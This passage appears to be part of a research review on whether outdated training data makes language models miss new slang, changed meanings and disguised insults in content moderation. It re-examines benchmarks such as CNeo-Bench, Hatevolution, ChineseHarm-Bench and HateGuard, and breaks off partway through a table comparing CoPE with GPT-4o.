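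A further experiment gives better evidence of resistance. The researchers supplied each word's actual parts as well as its definition. On older words, this fixed only 20% to 31% of the errors that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash still made when given the definition alone. But some of the errors are on questions that human annotators also disagree about, such as whether a word is a blend or an abbreviation.

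Written rules would need to make a model accept a new meaning for a word it already knows, which the formation task doesn't test. The task is still a reason to check whether a definition in the prompt changes the model's verdicts, particularly for familiar words.

### Old words with new meanings

Both Korean benchmarks exclude old words with new meanings, because it's hard to tell when a new meaning began. This is a serious gap for moderation, since insults are often old words used in new ways, such as "gammon" and "beta" in English.

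*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes 850 old words with new meanings among its 4,759 Chinese neologisms. One is the phrase for fish farming, which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. Of the 18 models tested, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot did best. It correctly defined 67.1% of the old words with new meanings and 67.7% of all the neologisms, while native speakers managed 83.0% and 85.6%. In a separate task, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.1 were right more than 96% of the time when choosing which of four sentences used a word in its new sense.

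The wording of the prompts may partly explain why changed meanings appeared no harder than new words. The prompt for definitions described the expression as a neologism or internet slang. The prompt for choosing a sentence specified that exactly one of the four used a new meaning, so a model could find the odd one out without knowing the new meaning. A moderation model has to recognize without such hints that "gammon" doesn't refer to ham, and this is the step most likely to fail.

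*CNeo-Bench* also can't show how much the cutoff matters, because it doesn't date the words or split the results by date. About half of the entries come from two wikis that explain them, so many explanations may have been in the training data. The amount of Chinese text in that data probably matters too, because GPT-5.1 defined 50.9% of the words, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model, defined 53.8%.

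GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 all failed to define 1,058 of the words. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models one example sentence for each of these words, they defined 37% to 50% of them, and with three sentences 53% to 67%. This supports the Korean finding that context helps, but a language model wrote the sentences after reading the definitions, so they may reveal more of the meaning than ordinary posts do.

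The collection also includes expressions that disguise words by replacing Chinese characters with similar-sounding ones. Kimi-K2.5 correctly explained 70.8% of these, compared with 94.0% for native speakers. It failed to restore the original wording for 27.9% of those it could explain, even when given an example sentence, and often gave a paraphrase instead. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the same kind of error with "river crab", which sounds like the Chinese word for "harmony" and is a sarcastic term for censorship. It explained the joke correctly but gave the original word as "delete". This error would matter little for a model that judges a post by its meaning, but more for a system that restores the original spelling and then checks it against a list of banned words.

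### Stated and effective cutoffs

These comparisons depend on knowing when a model's training data ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff. The effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, is the date of the version that the model matches most closely.

To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

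perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the month with the lowest average marks the effective cutoff.

The method gave the expected month for models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy from March 2023, but the models best matched versions from around 2019. Cheng and colleagues identify two causes. Recent crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, including old copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. Software that removes duplicates also misses copies with small differences, so a model may be trained on many old versions of a page and only one current version.

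Something similar could happen with slang. Training data collected after a word changes meaning still contains years of text that uses the old meaning. A model may therefore strongly favor the old meaning even if its training data includes the new one. This is an inference from the Wikipedia results, since Cheng and colleagues did not test slang, and the models they studied are now old and small.

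More recent models show mismatches too. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical method to find where their scores dropped. For gpt-oss-120B, the open model on which OpenAI based the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, the drop came in September 2023, though they give OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Part of the first drop may reflect caution, because the model declined to answer 29% of questions before the drop and 47% after.

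A model's effective cutoff can also be later than its stated one. The test on financial facts described earlier put GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff at June 2026, four months after the date OpenAI gives. If that is right, some of the 82 Korean words counted as post-cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol were available during its training. When the effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one, the pre-cutoff group contains words the model hardly saw. Both errors shrink the measured gap between the two groups, so the real effect of the cutoff is probably larger than the difference between 34.7% and 11.1%.

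## Tests on hateful posts dated by year, and on users who adapt

Scoring models on hateful posts from successive months or years tests moderation more directly than the vocabulary benchmarks do. Models usually score lower on later posts. In the largest such test of language models, however, most of the best model's decline comes from a change in the share of posts that are hateful, and that model's training data runs past the date of the last post.

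### Earlier classifiers

The first tests of this kind used small classifiers trained on labelled posts. An Italian team trained two classifiers on tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on monthly samples from September 2018 to February 2019. According to Justen and colleagues, F1 fell over those six months by 0.227 for the classifier based on BERT and by 0.284 for a simpler one. The share of hateful tweets in the samples also fell, which lowers F1 by itself.

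Justen and colleagues then made a more careful comparison, using comments that a German newspaper's moderators had accepted or rejected. They tested two classifiers on comments from November 2019 to June 2020. One was trained only on earlier comments, and the other on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period, including the test months.

| Training comments | F1, November 2019 | F1, June 2020 | F1, all eight months |
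| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier months only | .655 | .473 | .590 |
| Whole period | .693 | .572 | .632 |

Older training data clearly hurt performance, and the gap between the two classifiers grew from about 0.04 to 0.10. But the second classifier's score also fell, by 0.12, two-thirds as much as the first's. Only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test months, so old data may explain some of its loss. The comments may also have become harder to judge.

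The COVID-19 pandemic began partway through the test. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in those from March and April. These classifiers had no pretraining and relied on the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs in the comments, so they could not use a word that was missing from their labelled examples. A language model would at least have learned the ordinary vocabulary of epidemics from its pretraining.

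In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test block came later than the training block, but by little or nothing when it came earlier. They suggest that news coverage accumulates vocabulary, so recent comments still contain most of the words needed to understand older ones.

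Neither study could separate the age of the labels from the age of a model's general knowledge. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) came closer in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*. They fine-tuned ten pretrained models on hateful and harmless tweets posted between September 2013 and early March 2015, then tested them on tweets from the following 11 days. When they replaced part of the training set with tweets from those 11 days, accuracy rose by an average of 5.2% in relative terms.

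The newer training set also contained a larger share of hateful tweets. After Ushio and Camacho-Collados discarded tweets to give both sets the same share, the average gain fell to 3.1%, and two of the ten models did slightly worse when trained on the newer tweets. Having less training data may account for part of that change.

The remaining gain must come from recent labels rather than a later cutoff, because the pretraining text of all ten models ran to 2019 or later, years after the tweets. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that outdated fine-tuning data does more damage than outdated pretraining data. The tweets that recent labels corrected in every run included remarks about contestants on the television cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. Those remarks used familiar words about a current event, so a dictionary of new slang would not have helped.

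### Language models on posts from 2017 to 2022

In *Hatevolution* (June 2025), Di Bonaventura and colleagues moved from fine-tuned classifiers to models that mostly work from a prompt. They asked 20 models to classify Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as "respectful" or "toxic", and scored each year separately. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from .76 in 2017 to .60 in 2022.

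Most of the models similarly got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models miss newer insults such as "gammon" because they rely on older associations, for which their training data contains more evidence. This is close to the argument that fixed training data leaves models behind. But every post in the test predates GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff, so its decline falls entirely within its training period.

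Newer language might still be rarer in the training data, as the Korean neologisms were. But F1 also depends on the share of posts that are hateful, so it is worth checking first whether that share changed.

The published table of scores contains enough information to do this. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled a post hateful. Its recall on harmless posts was therefore 1, and its precision was simply p, the share of posts that were harmless. That gives

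F1 = 2p / (1 + p), and so p = F1 / (2 − F1)

FLAN-T5-small almost never predicted hate, so its F1 on harmless posts can be used to estimate their share of each sample. Its F1 was .671 in 2017 and .828 in 2022, which means harmless posts made up about 50% and 71% of those samples. These shares are approximate because the scores leave out answers that didn't follow the instructions, but other models that almost never predicted hate give shares within two points of these.

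With that share and GPT-4o's two F1 scores for 2017, one can work out its error rates. It caught about 81% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. Now suppose that both rates stayed the same. In 1,000 posts from 2022, about 294 would be hateful and 706 harmless. GPT-4o would catch 237 of the hateful posts and wrongly flag 217 of the harmless ones:

F1 = 2 × 237 / (237 + 217 + 294) = .63

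The same calculation for each year gives the following results.

| Year | Hateful share of posts | F1 expected from 2017 error rates | F1 reported for GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 50% | .76 | .76 |
| 2018 | 38% | .70 | .71 |
| 2019 | 33% | .67 | .67 |
| 2020 | 32% | .65 | .64 |
| 2021 | 30% | .64 | .63 |
| 2022 | 29% | .63 | .60 |

On these figures, the changing share of hateful posts accounts for about 0.13 of GPT-4o's 0.16 decline. It explains the whole decline up to 2019. From 2020 on, the reported scores are slightly lower than expected from the changing share alone, by 0.03 in 2022.

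That remainder seems to come from more false alarms rather than a failure to recognize new insults. GPT-4o's implied recall was still about 81% in 2022, while its false alarms rose from about 31% to 36% of harmless posts. Even this change may be due to chance. Only about a quarter of the comments in the source collection date from 2017 to 2019, and the collection generally grows from year to year, so the 2017 score probably rests on fewer than 260 posts, few enough that it could easily be off by 0.05.

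The change in the mix of posts also explains the example that Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the pattern. The F1 of mT0-large, an open multilingual model, fell from .50 to .38 on hateful posts and rose from .55 to .63 on harmless ones. If its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, the change in mix alone would have produced the same .38 and .63. FLAN-T5-small appears to improve much on harmless posts, even though it gave the same answer every time.

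GPT-3.5-turbo allows a rough check on the effect of the cutoff. Its stated cutoff is September 2021, so the 2022 posts were new to it but not to GPT-4o. By the same method, GPT-3.5-turbo caught about 94% of hateful posts in 2021 and 93% in 2022, while GPT-4o went from 85% to 81%. GPT-3.5-turbo's false alarms rose from 62% to 67% of harmless posts, while GPT-4o's did not rise. A cutoff effect should mainly show up as missed insults, and there is no sign of that here, but one pair of models and one year of posts is weak evidence.

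### What the dated posts contain

The posts come from a collection that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) built from forums connected with Singapore and its neighbours for *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. The collection is an odd source for a test of changing English because about 84% of its 15,000 labelled comments come from the Indonesia forum, 81% are in Indonesian, and the researchers filtered out comments written only in English.

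Haber and colleagues then ran the comments through Google Translate to test an English classifier. *Hatevolution* has 3,000 posts, the same number as their test set, so its "English version" is almost certainly this translation. Most of its insults are therefore Google's translations of Indonesian ones, and a new English insult like "gammon" would rarely appear. Translation also seems to remove useful information. The English classifier caught 49.6% of the attacks, while the best Indonesian classifier, which read the original comments, caught 68.2%.

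The labels don't quite fit the question either, because Haber and colleagues labelled "online attacks", meaning anger, aggression or malice directed at an identifiable target. About 71% of the attacks were aimed at individuals and only 9% at social groups, so most would not count as hate speech under a typical platform policy. A model that follows the prompt and calls a post toxic for its crude language is marked wrong if the post has no target. This may be one reason even GPT-4o flagged so many harmless posts. All three human reviewers gave the same verdict on only 49.4% of comments.

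The falling share of attacks may not reflect any real change on Reddit. To find enough attacks, Haber and colleagues chose 9,000 comments with a list of insulting keywords and another 5,000 with the help of a classifier, and picked only 1,000 at random. The share of attacks in a given year therefore depends partly on which comments these methods picked from that year.

### Sentence pairs that differ by one neologism

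A second experiment in *Hatevolution* removes the problem of a changing mix. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 pairs of Reddit sentences from NEO-BENCH. The two sentences in a pair mean the same thing, but one uses an established word and the other a neologism from 2020 to 2023. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as hateful or not. A model that understands the neologism should give both sentences the same label, so the researchers counted how often it didn't:

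label-flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[label of sentence 1 ≠ label of sentence 2]

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.

GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the pairs, or about 32 of them. GPT-3.5-turbo did so for 14.9%, and six of the 20 models exceeded 10%. Perspective, the older toxicity classifier, changed its label for only 2.9%. It had the highest F1, at .71 compared with GPT-4o's .66.

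These rates are hard to interpret because the experiment has no control pairs in which one familiar word replaces another. Models sometimes change their answers when a sentence is reworded in any way. If GPT-4o changed its answers on 7% of control pairs, the neologisms would explain very little. The measure also counts a change from a wrong label to a right one as a failure.

The dates offer little support for a cutoff effect. These are the flip rates by the year in which the neologism emerged:

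| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | September 2021 | 12.4% | 21.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 10.4% | 7.8% | 9.0% |

GPT-3.5-turbo did no worse on words from 2022, which it could not have seen, than on words from 2020. The published rates for 2023 are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that only eight pairs date from that year, too few to be useful. Di Bonaventura and colleagues take the stable rates as a sign that the models had not seen the test sentences before. The stable rates are also evidence that the age of the training data did not cause the flips.

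OpenAI's moderation tool gave every sentence the same label and had a macro-F1 of .484. By the formula used for FLAN-T5-small, this means that only about 6% of the sentences, or roughly 20 in 341, were hateful. Most of the flips must therefore involve harmless sentences. The experiment gives some idea of how steady the models are when a neologism appears, but it gives almost no evidence of how often new vocabulary makes them miss an insult.

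The test includes only about 47 pairs in which the neologism is an old word with a new meaning. GPT-4o changed its label on four of these, or 8.5%, compared with 11.4% for blends and other words formed from existing ones. As in the Chinese vocabulary tests, changed meanings were not especially difficult. This test, too, is easier than real posts, because its sentences were chosen to have a clear equivalent in older vocabulary.

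### Insults that develop over a century

Old words with new meanings matter more in moderation than their number in these tests suggests. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, collected 19 English words that gained an insulting sense while keeping a neutral one, including "snowflake", "swine", "scab", "tart" and "karen". They searched for them in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. "Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the posts, and 15 of the 19 words are more frequent in the older collection. The counts include every sense of a word, so they show that the words have long been in use but not when each became an insult. The collections also contain nothing from 1965 to 2000.

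The list is selective. Franzese and colleagues started from more than 21,000 entries in existing lists of abusive words, narrowed them down with frequency limits and language models, and checked the last 23 by hand. In the final automated step, two runs of the same model typically agreed on only about 20% of the words they picked, so the researchers pooled ten runs from each of two models and kept the words that both models had found. All 19 words moved from neutral to insulting. The researchers attribute this to their newspaper sources, which rarely printed abuse and so would not show an old slur becoming harmless.

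Franzese and colleagues present the list as a response to classifiers that lose accuracy over time, but they did not test any classifiers on it. For current models, most of these words would test the ability to tell two known senses apart in context, since the insulting sense of "snowflake" or "scab" was in use well before any recent cutoff. Newer training data would probably not help much with such errors. When meanings change this slowly, developers have years to catch up. Old training data is a risk mainly for words whose meaning has changed since the cutoff, and a list built from established reference works contains few of those.

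### Whether undated benchmarks are misleading

Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude more broadly that a model's score on an ordinary, undated hate speech benchmark does not predict how it will handle changing language. They ranked the 20 models on four such benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from the dated posts, using Spearman's coefficient, which is +1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The four coefficients ranged from −0.15 to −0.28.

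All four coefficients have 90% confidence intervals that include zero, as do the four for the neologism pairs. For HateCheck, a benchmark of short test sentences, the coefficient is −0.27, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.13. With only 20 models, the reported results could reflect no relationship or a weak positive one.

The coefficients also don't match the scores published alongside them. Ranking the 20 models by their average score on the dated posts and by their score on HateCheck gives a coefficient of about +0.70. The other three benchmarks give values between +0.66 and +0.75. All four are clearly above zero for a sample of 20. The reported negative values are therefore probably a calculation mistake. The published scores support the opposite conclusion, that models which do well on undated benchmarks also tend to do well on the dated posts.

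### Training on attempts to fool the model

The main exceptions to that tendency are classifiers trained against people trying to deceive them. In the Dynabench project, people write posts designed to fool the current classifier, and the developers add those posts to the training data for the next version. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested versions from four successive rounds, all based on RoBERTa, a small model related to BERT.

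| Version | F1 on HateCheck | F1 on Dynabench | Average F1 on dated posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | .62 | .58 | .60 |
| Round 2 | .83 | .70 | .55 |
| Round 3 | .92 | .81 | .56 |
| Round 4 | .95 | .81 | .59 |

The extra rounds produced large gains on the two undated benchmarks and none on the dated posts. The first version also had the highest F1 on the neologism pairs and changed its label least often. The gains on Dynabench are partly circular, because the later versions were trained on the same kind of posts the benchmark contains.

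The averages don't show that the additional training made the classifier more likely to flag both attacks and harmless posts. By the method used for GPT-4o, the first version caught about 23% of the attacks from 2022 and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless posts. The fourth version caught about 30% of the attacks, still missing most of them, and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless posts.

These versions had learned to detect hate speech in English, while the dated posts are mostly translated from Indonesian, and the attacks among them are mostly aimed at individuals. These differences in subject and style may well matter more than the dates, so the result does not show that adversarial training fails because language changes. It does suggest that training against one group of determined writers prepares a model mainly for writing like theirs.

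### Users who adapt to the moderation system

People trying to get a harmful post past a moderation system can also respond to its decisions, which no fixed collection of posts can reproduce. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that seven leading models failed about 80% of the time on average against repeated rewriting of harmful Chinese posts, and that fine-tuning smaller models on past moderation data helped little. A failure rate against a persistent opponent is naturally much higher than the share of ordinary posts that a platform misses, but it indicates how much protection remains once someone probes the system.

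A later training cutoff would not solve this problem, because the model already knows the insult and only fails to recognize it in an unusual form. Newer training text might contain last year's disguises, but users choose new ones after seeing which posts the current system removes. They begin testing the system after the model has been trained, so even a new model can fail in the same way within hours of its release.

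People who use a new word, by contrast, want others to understand it, so they keep using the same form, and explanations and examples build up in the text that later models learn from. The same happens when a disguise becomes popular, so a model with a later cutoff may well have learned it. If moderators record a missed post only as "evasion", they can't tell whether newer training data would have helped. They would also need to record when the form first appeared and how widely people were using it before the model's cutoff.

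## Experiments that add written rules to the prompt

If a model doesn't know what current violations look like, the simplest remedy is to describe them in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried this with ChineseHarm-Bench, running the same models on the same 6,000 texts with and without an expert-written rule base. The rules raised the overall score of every model except the smallest, but whether they did so by filling gaps in the models' knowledge is much less clear.

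### How the annotators wrote the rules

ChineseHarm-Bench covers five kinds of violation (gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud and illicit advertising) and has a sixth category for harmless content. The violations come from the internal records of a large Chinese social platform, which supplied about 15,000 posts of each kind. To get a varied sample, Liu and colleagues removed duplicates, grouped the posts in each category into 100 clusters by similarity and drew 20 from each cluster, leaving 2,000 candidates per category.

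The platform's labels contained mistakes, so three professional annotators checked the candidate posts and discarded those that did not belong in their category. The annotators started with an empty list of rules and added or revised a rule whenever a true violation matched none. The researchers then drew 1,000 of the remaining posts at random for each category.

The finished rules fit on a page. Some explain slang. For instance, "Canada" can refer to Canada 28, an online gambling game, and "minesweeper" to a way of gambling with the digital red envelopes people send on WeChat. Others describe familiar schemes, such as scammers posing as police officers or couriers.

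Each model had to choose one of the six labels for each text. Without the rule base, the prompt named the categories but did not define them.

### Gains and losses by category

These are the macro-F1 scores for ten of the models, all from 2024 or early 2025:

| Model | Without rules | With rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .73 | .80 |
| GPT-4o | .71 | .78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .71 | .74 |
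| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .69 | .74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .63 | .72 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | .57 | .74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .57 | .69 |
| o3-mini | .51 | .57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | .41 | .46 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | .09 | .07 |

The drop for the smallest Qwen model means little. A program that gave every text the same label would score .05, so this model could barely do the task with or without rules.

The results vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. The second column below gives the mean change in F1 for the first eight models in the table, and the other columns show two of those models before and after the rules were available.

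| Category | Mean change | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit advertising | +.19 | .52 → .69 | .57 → .72 |
| Gambling | +.17 | .72 → .91 | .76 → .87 |
| Fraud | +.09 | .63 → .51 | .11 → .36 |
| Pornography | +.04 | .76 → .77 | .76 → .81 |
| Harmless | +.03 | .75 → .75 | .80 → .78 |
| Abuse | +.01 | .84 → .82 | .79 → .78 |

Rules that list more slang didn't consistently produce larger gains. The gambling and pornography rules both list many coded words, but the gambling rules helped a lot and the pornography rules helped little. The rules made almost no difference for abuse, the category in which new insults and disguised spellings should matter most. The abuse rules describe sound-alikes and invented jargon in general terms but don't list any specific insults.

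Gemini 2.0 Flash may have lost points on fraud because of how the rules separate fraud from illicit advertising. A job advert that promises a high commission counts as fraud, while one that offers a small commission for simple tasks counts as illicit advertising. Each text gets only one label, so a model that puts an advert in the wrong category loses points on fraud even if it recognizes that the advert is a violation.

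### Training a small model on posts written from the rules

Liu and colleagues also used the rules to produce training data. They gave GPT-4o, the "teacher" model, a description of an imaginary author, a platform, a text length, a rule to break and sometimes an evasion tactic, such as sound-alike words or emojis. GPT-4o then wrote a matching post. The researchers collected 3,000 of these posts per category, including harmless ones, and fine-tuned small models to label them.

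For comparison, they trained the same small models on texts that GPT-4o had written without seeing the rules. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Training | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | .46 |
| Fine-tuned on texts written without the rules | .57 |
| Fine-tuned on texts written from the rules | .77 |

The model had the full rule base in its prompt in all three cases, so the rise from .57 to .77 does not measure the effect of adding rules to the prompt. The difference between the last two cases measures the value of training examples based on the rules. Those examples probably resembled the test posts more closely, because the annotators had written the rules from the same collection.

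The result is still useful to a platform that can't afford to run a large model on every post, because the fine-tuned 7B model came within .01 of GPT-4o with rules. Removing the evasion tactics lowered the 7B model's macro-F1 a little, from .77 to .73, but its F1 on abuse stayed at .75.

### Whether outdated knowledge explains the gains

The annotators wrote the rules while reading the same pool of posts that supplied the test. Every violation they kept either matched a rule or led to a new one, so the rule base covers the test violations by design. On a live platform, people have to write rules before the next posts arrive, and some of those posts will match none of the rules.

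The violations also have no published dates beyond "recent years". Many may predate the models' cutoffs, in which case the models could have learned the slang during training. Without dates, readers cannot check whether the rules help more with newer posts, as they should if old training data is the problem.

A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the rules define the categories. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of .11 on fraud, far below the .38 of Qwen-2.5-3B. It probably recognized many of the scams but put them under another heading, such as illicit advertising. Even a model with perfectly current knowledge would need to know how this benchmark defines its categories.

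The harmless texts come from Alpaca-Chinese, a dataset for training chatbots, rather than from ordinary posts on the platform. A rule that lists "Canada" as gambling slang could cause a model to flag a post about a holiday there, and this benchmark would be unlikely to reveal this error.

A better test of staleness would apply rules based on older posts to newer ones. It would also give the model without rules a plain definition of each category, so that any remaining difference came from the slang and examples. The experiment shows that written rules help models sort violations the way a platform does, but it provides little evidence that the models had fallen behind.

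### HateGuard and three waves of hate

An earlier experiment used dated posts and updated its prompts as events unfolded. In December 2023, Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues introduced HateGuard, a system based on GPT-4, in *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). They tested it on 4,000 labelled tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine.

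HateGuard starts with 10 to 20 tweets from the beginning of each quarter. Software extracts keywords from them and checks a dictionary database to find new ones. The system adds the new targets and insults to a series of prompts. GPT-4 then answers, one question at a time, whether each tweet mentions a person or an identity, whether it contains derogatory words, whether those words are aimed at that target, and whether they incite hate. For example, GPT-4 recognized "maskhole" as an insult aimed at people who refused to wear masks.

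Vishwamitra and colleagues report improvements of 10.59% to 88%. Those figures match relative gains in accuracy on vaccine-related hate. The 88% gain is over a small model trained on a few examples, which scored .50 against HateGuard's .94. The 10.59% gain is over GPT-4 itself, which scored .85 when given a general prompt with a short definition of hateful comments. The second comparison is better evidence for the value of updated prompts because the model is the same.

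| Wave | Accuracy, general prompt / HateGuard | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older people (2020) | .84 / .95 | .69 / .94 | .88 / .94 |
| Asian people (2020) | .87 / .95 | .82 / .95 | .96 / .94 |
| Masks (2020) | .84 / .96 | .74 / .96 | .80 / .93 |
| Vaccines (2020) | .85 / .94 | .73 / .94 | .90 / .93 |
| US Capitol (2021) | .83 / .92 | .75 / .92 | .90 / .92 |
| Ukraine (2022) | .87 / .94 | .79 / .95 | .93 / .94 |

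With the general prompt, GPT-4 already caught about 90% of the hateful tweets. HateGuard raised average recall only from .90 to .93 but average precision from .75 to .94, so it mostly reduced false alarms. If unfamiliar insults had been GPT-4's main problem, it should have missed far more tweets with the general prompt.

The dates of the tweets support the same conclusion. The original GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021. If the experiments used that version, the Ukraine wave was the only one posted entirely after the cutoff. Yet the general prompt did as well on that wave as on any other, and HateGuard improved accuracy least there. Much of the language in those tweets may have been ordinary abuse directed at a new target.

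HateGuard's gain in precision probably came partly from its questions, which follow nearly the same steps as the code book used to label the tweets. The code book asked whether a tweet named a target, contained derogatory language and aimed that language at the target, while the general prompt used a different definition. HateGuard therefore had both newer words and better information about how the annotators defined hate. Vishwamitra and colleagues didn't test the questions without the new terms, so the results can't separate these two effects.

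### Rules written by Reddit communities

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, tested GPT-3.5 with rules that 95 Reddit communities had written for themselves. They gave the model each community's description and rules, then asked whether it would remove comments that human moderators had removed or left up in 2016 and 2017. For the median community, moderators had removed 83% of the comments that GPT-3.5 flagged (its precision), but GPT-3.5 flagged only 39.8% of the comments that moderators had removed (its recall).

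Accuracy varied widely between communities. It was about 82% for one about films and 38.5% for one in which scientists answer questions. The published precision and recall imply that moderators had removed about two-thirds of the comments scored for the science community, although the design called for half. This partly explains why accuracy was below 50%, since a model that rarely removes comments gets most of such a sample wrong. The moderators also needed expert knowledge to judge whether a scientific answer was good enough, which a list of rules doesn't supply.

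The experiment provides little evidence of how much the rules helped, because GPT-3.5 always had them. Kumar and colleagues also added Reddit's site-wide guidelines in three communities, and F1 changed by no more than .02. They appear to have downloaded the communities' rules years after the moderators made their decisions, so some errors may come from rules that had changed in the meantime.

More worryingly, a newer version of the model did worse with the same rules and comments. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a median recall of 63% and an F1 of .68, while the June version had a recall of 40% and an F1 of .53. A platform that switches to a newer model to get more current vocabulary may therefore also change how strictly it enforces its rules, even if the rules stay the same.

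### Current models with a full platform policy

Newer models seem to make good use of detailed rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which the researchers had labelled themselves (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*). Of these posts, 1,000 were a random sample of everything on the platform between March and December 2025. Only 2.7% of that sample were violations, so this test is much closer to real conditions than ChineseHarm-Bench.

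The researchers divided Bluesky's policy into short definitions of each label (242 words), the reasons behind the rules (1,574 words) and detailed instructions with exceptions (1,198 words). Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions its human moderators use, so the detailed part came from Hive, a company whose software applies several of the labels automatically.

Models given only the short definitions flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed instructions roughly halved the number of flagged posts and improved F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of .60 on the random sample of posts, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 reached .52, and GPT-5.6 reached .41. Bluesky's existing system scored .22 because it missed almost all the violations. The random sample contained fewer than 30 violations, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

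As with HateGuard, the extra text helped mainly by reducing false alarms. It also helped GPT-5.6, even though the posts predate the February 2026 cutoff that OpenAI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. Detailed rules can evidently improve moderation even when the training data is recent enough, so an improvement after adding rules is not a sign that a model is out of date.

The models used the policy unevenly. Majumdar and colleagues asked for verdicts on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, along with the rules supporting each verdict, and Gemma 4 cited only half of the 177 rules. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and the rules a model cites are not necessarily the ones that decided its verdict. Still, a platform can't assume that adding a sentence to a long policy will change the relevant decisions.

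Some disagreements came from the policy rather than the models. Gemma 4 labelled certain posts "rude" that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. When two of the researchers reviewed these cases, they agreed on which model's label was better only 40% of the time. Newer training data would not settle such cases, and a longer prompt could do so only if someone first decided what the rule meant.

### Models trained to read a policy

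Several developers now train models to apply whatever policy appears in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons through the policy before it labels a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model judged texts against several policies at once and was scored correct only if every label was right.

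| Model | All labels correct |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

The strict scoring makes these results look worse than they are. With five policies, a model that got 86% of individual decisions right would get all five right only about 47% of the time if its errors were independent. It is more useful to compare gpt-oss-safeguard-120b with gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI started from. Training raised the score by almost 14 points on OpenAI's own test, but raised F1 by less than 3 points on each of two public benchmarks.

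OpenAI also states that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A written policy may therefore be less accurate than a trained classifier when a rule is stable and has plenty of labelled examples. It has a clearer advantage when a rule is new and nobody has had time to collect labels.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method designed to make a model base its labels on the policy's wording. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, the company that developed the model. The team wrote strict and permissive policies for the same kind of harm, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on posts whose correct label changed with the policy. For example, a post might violate a rule against all demeaning remarks but be allowed under one against only violent threats. Because the same post appears with opposite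 labels, the model can't succeed just by learning what hateful posts usually look like.

This requires unambiguous policies. To find unclear passages, the researchers had a language model reword each policy, labelled the same posts with both versions and reviewed the posts on which the labels differed. They revised the policy until the labels from the two versions matched with an F1 above .90.

| F1 | CoPE | GPT-4o |
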